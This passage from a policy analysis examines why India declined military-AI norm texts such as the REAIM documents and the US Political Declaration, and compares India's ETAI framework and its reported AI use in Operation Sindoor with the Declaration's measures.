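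India's behaviour elsewhere does not fit that explanation well. On 20 February 2026, fifteen days after the A Coruña summit closed, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the supply chain for AI hardware. Banerjee's *India & the Pax Silica Consortium* counts India as the twelfth signatory, and Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative* openly presents the group as a way to counter China. In November India signed the San Francisco Declaration under the same initiative. IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) describes the declaration as a US-led text with ten signatories on protecting the technologies, infrastructure and supply chains that AI depends on. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that it covers critical minerals, chip design and energy networks.

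India is evidently willing to sign plurilateral, American-led AI texts that are partly directed against China. But these texts concern supplies that India wants, while the Political Declaration concerns the conduct of its armed forces. India had asked at the UN for "equitable access" to AI, and a supply-chain pact at least promises some. The offers also came from different US administrations, so India's choices in 2026 are only indirect evidence of what it thought of Washington's offer in 2023.

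The REAIM texts are better evidence, because India declined all three even though none was an American document and the United States did not endorse the Pathways. American sponsorship may have added to India's doubts about the Political Declaration, but it can't explain the REAIM refusals.

There is also no clear public evidence that Washington asked India to endorse the declaration. Raja Mohan wrote in 2024 that the United States was approaching many countries in the Global South for support, but he did not say that India was one of them. Endorsers promise to promote the measures to other states, so an approach to New Delhi would have been routine.

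The two countries had opportunities to discuss it. DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2026) reproduces an official notice of the 24th plenary of the India-US Joint Technical Group, where defence officials discuss science and technology. The group met in New Delhi on 3 and 4 February 2026, and the A Coruña summit opened on the second day. There is no public record of whether they talked about norms for military AI.

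### Pakistan's endorsements and the absence of the United States and China

Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint and the Pathways, which weakens several explanations for India's refusal, because Pakistan also has nuclear weapons and is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Blueprint's nuclear clause resembles a commitment that SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) traces to a 2022 working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for a conference of that treaty. India might well dislike the clause's origins, but Pakistan had the same reasons to dislike them and still endorsed the Blueprint.

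Endorsing has not visibly slowed Pakistan's military programme either. In February 2026, the month of the A Coruña summit, its air force completed Golden Eagle, an exercise that combined crewed aircraft with strike drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving onto a target. Sahar Khan describes the exercise in *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a commentary for APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists. If endorsement restricts a military so little, the argument that India must stay out to keep up with Pakistan is much weaker.

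But the two countries have different interests. Khan describes Pakistan as a vocal advocate of binding limits on autonomous weapons and says that its army invests in AI mainly to counter India's growing technological advantage. The weaker side in an arms race has good reason to want limits on both sides. Pakistan may therefore hope that the norms will harden, as India fears they will, and an Indian official could read Pakistan's endorsements as a warning.

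China's record supports India's caution only in part. China did not endorse the Blueprint or the Pathways, so by endorsing either, India would have made commitments that China had not. But China and the United States both endorsed the Call in The Hague in 2023 and India still refused, so a fear of limits that apply to India but not China cannot explain that decision.

Neither power endorsed the Pathways in 2026, so India was not alone in staying out, and the text was worth less as a common standard. Their absence also gives other states more room to shape REAIM. RSIS's *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* describes REAIM as an initiative that middle powers lead and sustain, and says the organisers need to show what it adds to the UN resolutions on military AI. India has been asking them much the same question from outside. The organisers have not decided whether the next summit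 should produce another document for states to endorse, so India has a chance to influence the format before a text exists.

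## India's military AI and its own rules for it

How much India would give up by endorsing one of the four texts depends partly on how its armed forces use AI now and how they want to use it next. Most of the systems officials have described help people find, sort or translate information. Indian companies and laboratories are also researching autonomous weapons. None of the four texts bans such systems or this research.

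### Institutions, programmes and money

India's current arrangements for military AI come from a task force that N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Sons, led in 2018. Its June report recommended a high-level council, an agency to run projects, a network of test beds and an AI allocation within the annual defence budget, according to Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*. The government set up the council and the agency in 2019. The defence minister chairs the Defence AI Council, which guides the armed forces' adoption of AI. The Defence AI Project Agency works under the top official for defence production, according to India Strategic's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology*. Both exist to speed up adoption, and there is no public sign that either reviews individual systems for safety or legality.

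In July 2022 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, launched 75 AI products and technologies that companies and laboratories had already developed. India's state-owned defence companies have a separate roadmap of 70 projects, and OpenGov Asia reports that 40 were complete. The count of 26 out of 61 in the Indian Defence Industries headline is probably earlier. Neither count measures how many systems soldiers use.

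Official figures for military AI spending are scarce. In August 2022 a junior defence minister told Parliament that the Department of Defence Production had set aside Rs 100 crore a year (1 billion rupees, then about $13 million) for the armed forces' AI projects. The civilian IndiaAI Mission has Rs 10,372 crore over five years, roughly twenty times as much per year. The defence figure covers only one department, and no public total includes DRDO and the three services. Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026) reported in April that Sarvam, an Indian AI company, and other start-ups were in talks with the defence ministry about a Rs 300 crore centre.

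In October 2026 Sarvam signed an agreement with the headquarters that coordinates the three services. It covers AI applications, research, knowledge management, training and decision support, according to Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026). IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) confirms that it includes the army, navy and air force. In 2025 the same headquarters had helped draw up a 15-year capability roadmap that lists uses for defence AI. In November 2026 it publicised a seminar on "AI vs AI", where officers, academics and companies discussed AI-enabled weapons and human-machine teams, according to IANS's *Air Marshal Tejinder Singh stresses AI-linked operational preparedness* (2026).

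*Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, contains the fullest official list of India's military AI projects and quotes the defence ministry at length. The ministry named face recognition and translation as current uses of AI in surveillance. Its laboratories have field-tested AI for missiles and are developing automatic target recognition for torpedoes, underwater mines and unmanned submarines. A list of research areas includes "Lethal Autonomous weapon systems" without comment. On doctrine, the ministry said only that the forces were still drawing up a plan to bring AI and other new technologies into warfare.

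The ministry told the committee that autonomous weapons could extend the battlefield and keep soldiers out of dangerous missions. But it said that AI techniques are "not amenable for verified decision making" and so are likely to have unintended results. It thought that semi-automatic control, with AI making recommendations, could be very effective. A government that holds this view would lose little for now by accepting the Blueprint's phrase "appropriate human involvement".

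India might lose more later. Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, describes a path on which humans first take part in every decision, then supervise and intervene only when necessary, and finally let the system run almost on its own. Gowri works at an air-power think tank in New Delhi and does not speak for the government, but India may well want to keep that option. The Political Declaration would still allow it, because its measures apply to autonomous systems without prohibiting them.

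Dependence on foreign technology probably restricts India's military AI more than an endorsement would. The ministry told the committee that India depends on imported accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Gowri adds that equipment sometimes arrives so late that it is already out of date, and that India runs open-source language models on Western cloud services.

### AI in the fighting of May 2025

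Operation Sindoor was India's military operation against Pakistan from 7 to 10 May 2025. Much of the public detail about its use of AI comes from one officer, Lt Gen Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems at the time and briefed reporters that October. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) reports that the army used about 23 applications to build a shared picture of operations, intelligence and logistics. AI tools combined data from many sensors, assessed threats and reviewed the previous three hours of fighting. They also produced heat maps that helped commanders decide where to send resources. A weather application forecast conditions deep inside Pakistan, which helped the artillery fire accurately at long range.

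Another application collated electronic intelligence. Radars and radios give off recognisable signals, and India had 26 years of records of Pakistan's signals, including where equipment had moved and which unit used it. The army combined a model built on those records with live feeds to estimate where a particular gun or missile unit would be. Feeds from drones, radars and satellites appeared on a single screen for a commander to act on, as The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* explains.

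Rediff quotes Sahni as claiming "over 90 per cent accuracy", while The Tribune gives 94 per cent for locating targets and enabling strikes on them. The headline of another Tribune article, *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor*, applies the figure to hits. That is a different claim, because a shell can miss a gun whose position is known exactly.

Even as a measure of locating targets, 94 per cent is hard to interpret. If there were 100 missile units near the border, the software might find 94 of them but also report 40 in places where there are none. Or 94 of every 100 reports might be right while the software misses half the units. A family living near a wrongly reported position would care mostly about false reports, and the army has not published how often they occur.

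Sahni said the army kept a "human in the loop" throughout. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* also reports that AI shortened the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Both can be true, but a commander with less time to check a recommendation has less real control over the result. When a reporter asked whether AI had located enemy infantry, Sahni referred to "reasonably assured models", satellite tracking and live feeds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Steered Planning and Targeting in Operation Sindoor, Army Says*. None of these accounts describes a weapon that chose its own target.

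The Tribune also reports that the army modified the electronic intelligence application "in record time" during the operation. It is unclear whether anyone tested the new version before commanders relied on it. A strict rule on retesting might have delayed the improvement until after the four-day conflict, so Indian officers could reasonably want to keep the freedom to modify software quickly. But the Political Declaration calls only for "appropriate and rigorous testing", which leaves room for a short test in an emergency.

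### The army's account of human responsibility

Lt Gen Vipul Shinghal gave the army's view of human responsibility at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 (transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*, 2026). He described a scenario in which software recommends an immediate strike, with high confidence, and the commander has only seconds to decide. The commander senses that something is wrong and waits. The "enemy troops" turn out to be civilians whose evacuation began a few minutes earlier and is not yet in the data. Shinghal did not say when or where this happened, so it is best read as an illustration, not as evidence about Operation Sindoor.

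He then made four points:

- Some decisions must always remain human, and human control has to be "institutionalized into law and moral accountability". Shinghal worried that a recommendation with 90 per cent accuracy gives a commander who follows it a "moral buffer" if it proves wrong.
- Militaries must treat AI systems that can cause harm as weapons, not as software, and test them in field conditions, where dust, smoke and deception confuse sensors.
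- A commander must know what data a system uses and how its developers trained it.
- Commanders and their staff need training, which the army has begun to provide.

Very little of this conflicts with the Political Declaration. Its preamble, in the copy that AGORA hosts, places the use of military AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Shinghal went further on transparency. He wanted the commander to understand the system's data, whereas the Declaration requires only that "relevant defense personnel" can audit it.

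Shinghal also called for "governance frameworks and legal provisions" on AI systems and autonomous weapons, and said India had the credibility to lead the discussion of them. A general's speech does not set policy, but this one suggests that the army would have little difficulty accepting the principles in the four texts.

### The ETAI framework

India's main domestic framework for military AI is Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI), which comes with guidelines for the armed forces. DRDO's Scientific Analysis Group wrote ETAI. General Anil Chauhan, then India's most senior officer, and Samir V. Kamat, the head of DRDO, launched it on 17 October 2024, five weeks after the Seoul summit. The launch release sets out five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework adds criteria for judging whether a system meets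 them, and the guidelines list measures that developers should take while building the system.

A senior DRDO scientist described ETAI at the launch as a "risk-based assessment framework". Such frameworks generally require more evidence for systems that could do more harm, so a targeting tool would face stricter tests than payroll software. The release does not explain how ETAI ranks risk, who does the ranking or what happens to a system that fails. The framework's full text does not appear to be public.

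Official descriptions of ETAI's status seem to contradict each other. India said in its 2025 submission to the UN that it "is developing" the framework. In October 2026 Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of India's Parliament, told the General Assembly's First Committee that India "has developed" it, according to IANS. Sehrawat's wording is right about the document, since the defence ministry told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that ETAI had "already been developed & released in Oct 2024". But the ministry also listed a "framework, toolkit and methodology" for trustworthy AI as something DRDO was still developing. Most likely, the framework was finished in 2024 and work on the tools for applying it continued.

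It is less clear whether anyone has to use ETAI. The release says it offers developers and evaluators "a structured approach", which is not the language of an order. The ministry told the committee that India still needed to adopt frameworks for trustworthy AI ("ETAI Framework or other"), set national standards for testing AI, and strengthen "safety, ethics, and accountability for AI in combat". This suggests that ETAI was not yet both compulsory and complete.

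Gowri reaches a similar conclusion, writing that India's governance of defence AI "lacks explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms". It relies on organisations' internal practices, with no legal penalty for ignoring them. The criticism is fair, though the Political Declaration has no penalties either. Procurement might be a better place to enforce ETAI. India's defence acquisition rules have explicitly covered AI projects since a revision in April 2024, so the ministry could refuse to buy any system that lacks an ETAI assessment. It is not known to have made this a condition of purchase.

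There are no public ETAI results or audits. The framework was seven months old when Operation Sindoor began, but Sahni's reported remarks do not mention it. It is unclear whether evaluators had used the framework on any of the 23 applications.

### ETAI and the Political Declaration compared

The table compares the Declaration's ten measures with what India has published about ETAI. A gap in the middle column may mean only that the detail is in the unpublished text.

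| Political Declaration | ETAI, as published | Other Indian statements |
|---|---|---|
| A. Adopt the principles | Written for the armed forces; not known to be compulsory | Ministry still recommends adopting "ETAI Framework or other" |
| B. Legal review | Not mentioned | Humanitarian law applies fully |
| C. Senior oversight of high-consequence systems | Not mentioned | Defence minister chairs the AI council, which has no known role in approving systems |
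| D. Minimise bias | Fairness | Ministry: officers' experience can help make training data unbiased |
| E. Appropriate care by personnel | Measures for developers | Ministry plans human oversight of critical operations |
| F. Methods that defence staff can audit | Transparency | Shinghal: commanders must know the data and training |
| G. Train users and approvers | Not mentioned | Shinghal: the army is training commanders and staff |
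| H. Explicit, well-defined uses | Not mentioned | None found |
| I. Test over the whole life of a system | Reliability and robustness; safety and security | Ministry plans logging and monitoring after deployment |
| J. Ability to switch a system off | Not mentioned; "safety" may cover it | None found |

ETAI and the Declaration overlap mainly on engineering issues, namely testing, documentation and bias. ETAI also includes privacy, which is not among the Declaration's ten measures, and Chauhan particularly stressed resisting enemy attacks. The Declaration covers more of the human decisions about a system, such as who approves it, who uses it and for what purpose.

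Shinghal's scenario involves software that proposes targets from drone video and radio intercepts. If the army were considering this software, evaluators using ETAI would presumably class it as high-risk. To test reliability, they might measure how often it mistakes civilians for soldiers in smoke or poor light. To test security, they could try to fool it with decoy transmitters. They would look for records of its training data and check whether it makes more mistakes in some regions than in others, perhaps because villagers there drive the same trucks as the army. They would also ask how it stores civilian phone calls that it picks up by accident.

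The software could pass all of these tests and still propose the strike on the evacuees, because it recognised a group of people correctly but lacked the latest information about who they were. Evaluators might catch this if they thought to test it with data several minutes old.

Under the Declaration, the army has several other chances to prevent the mistake. Lawyers might approve the software only for areas without civilians. Engineers might restrict it to a defined use, such as finding artillery, so that it never proposed a crowd on foot as a target. A senior official could demand a live link to the civil authorities before approving it. Training against automation bias would make the commander more likely to pause. If the software kept proposing civilians, staff could switch it off. None of these steps guarantees a good outcome, and neither ETAI's published principles nor the Declaration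 sets a minimum time for a commander to decide.

India may already take many of these steps under unpublished military orders. If so, endorsing the Declaration would change little in practice beyond adding the promise to release "appropriate information". If not, ETAI as published does not supply the missing steps. India told the UN in 2025 that the five principles "provide a foundation for further discussions" on regulating military AI, but other governments cannot do much with five headings. They would learn more about India's practice from the criteria and risk categories than from its endorsement of the Declaration, and India could publish these while keeping every system's test results secret.
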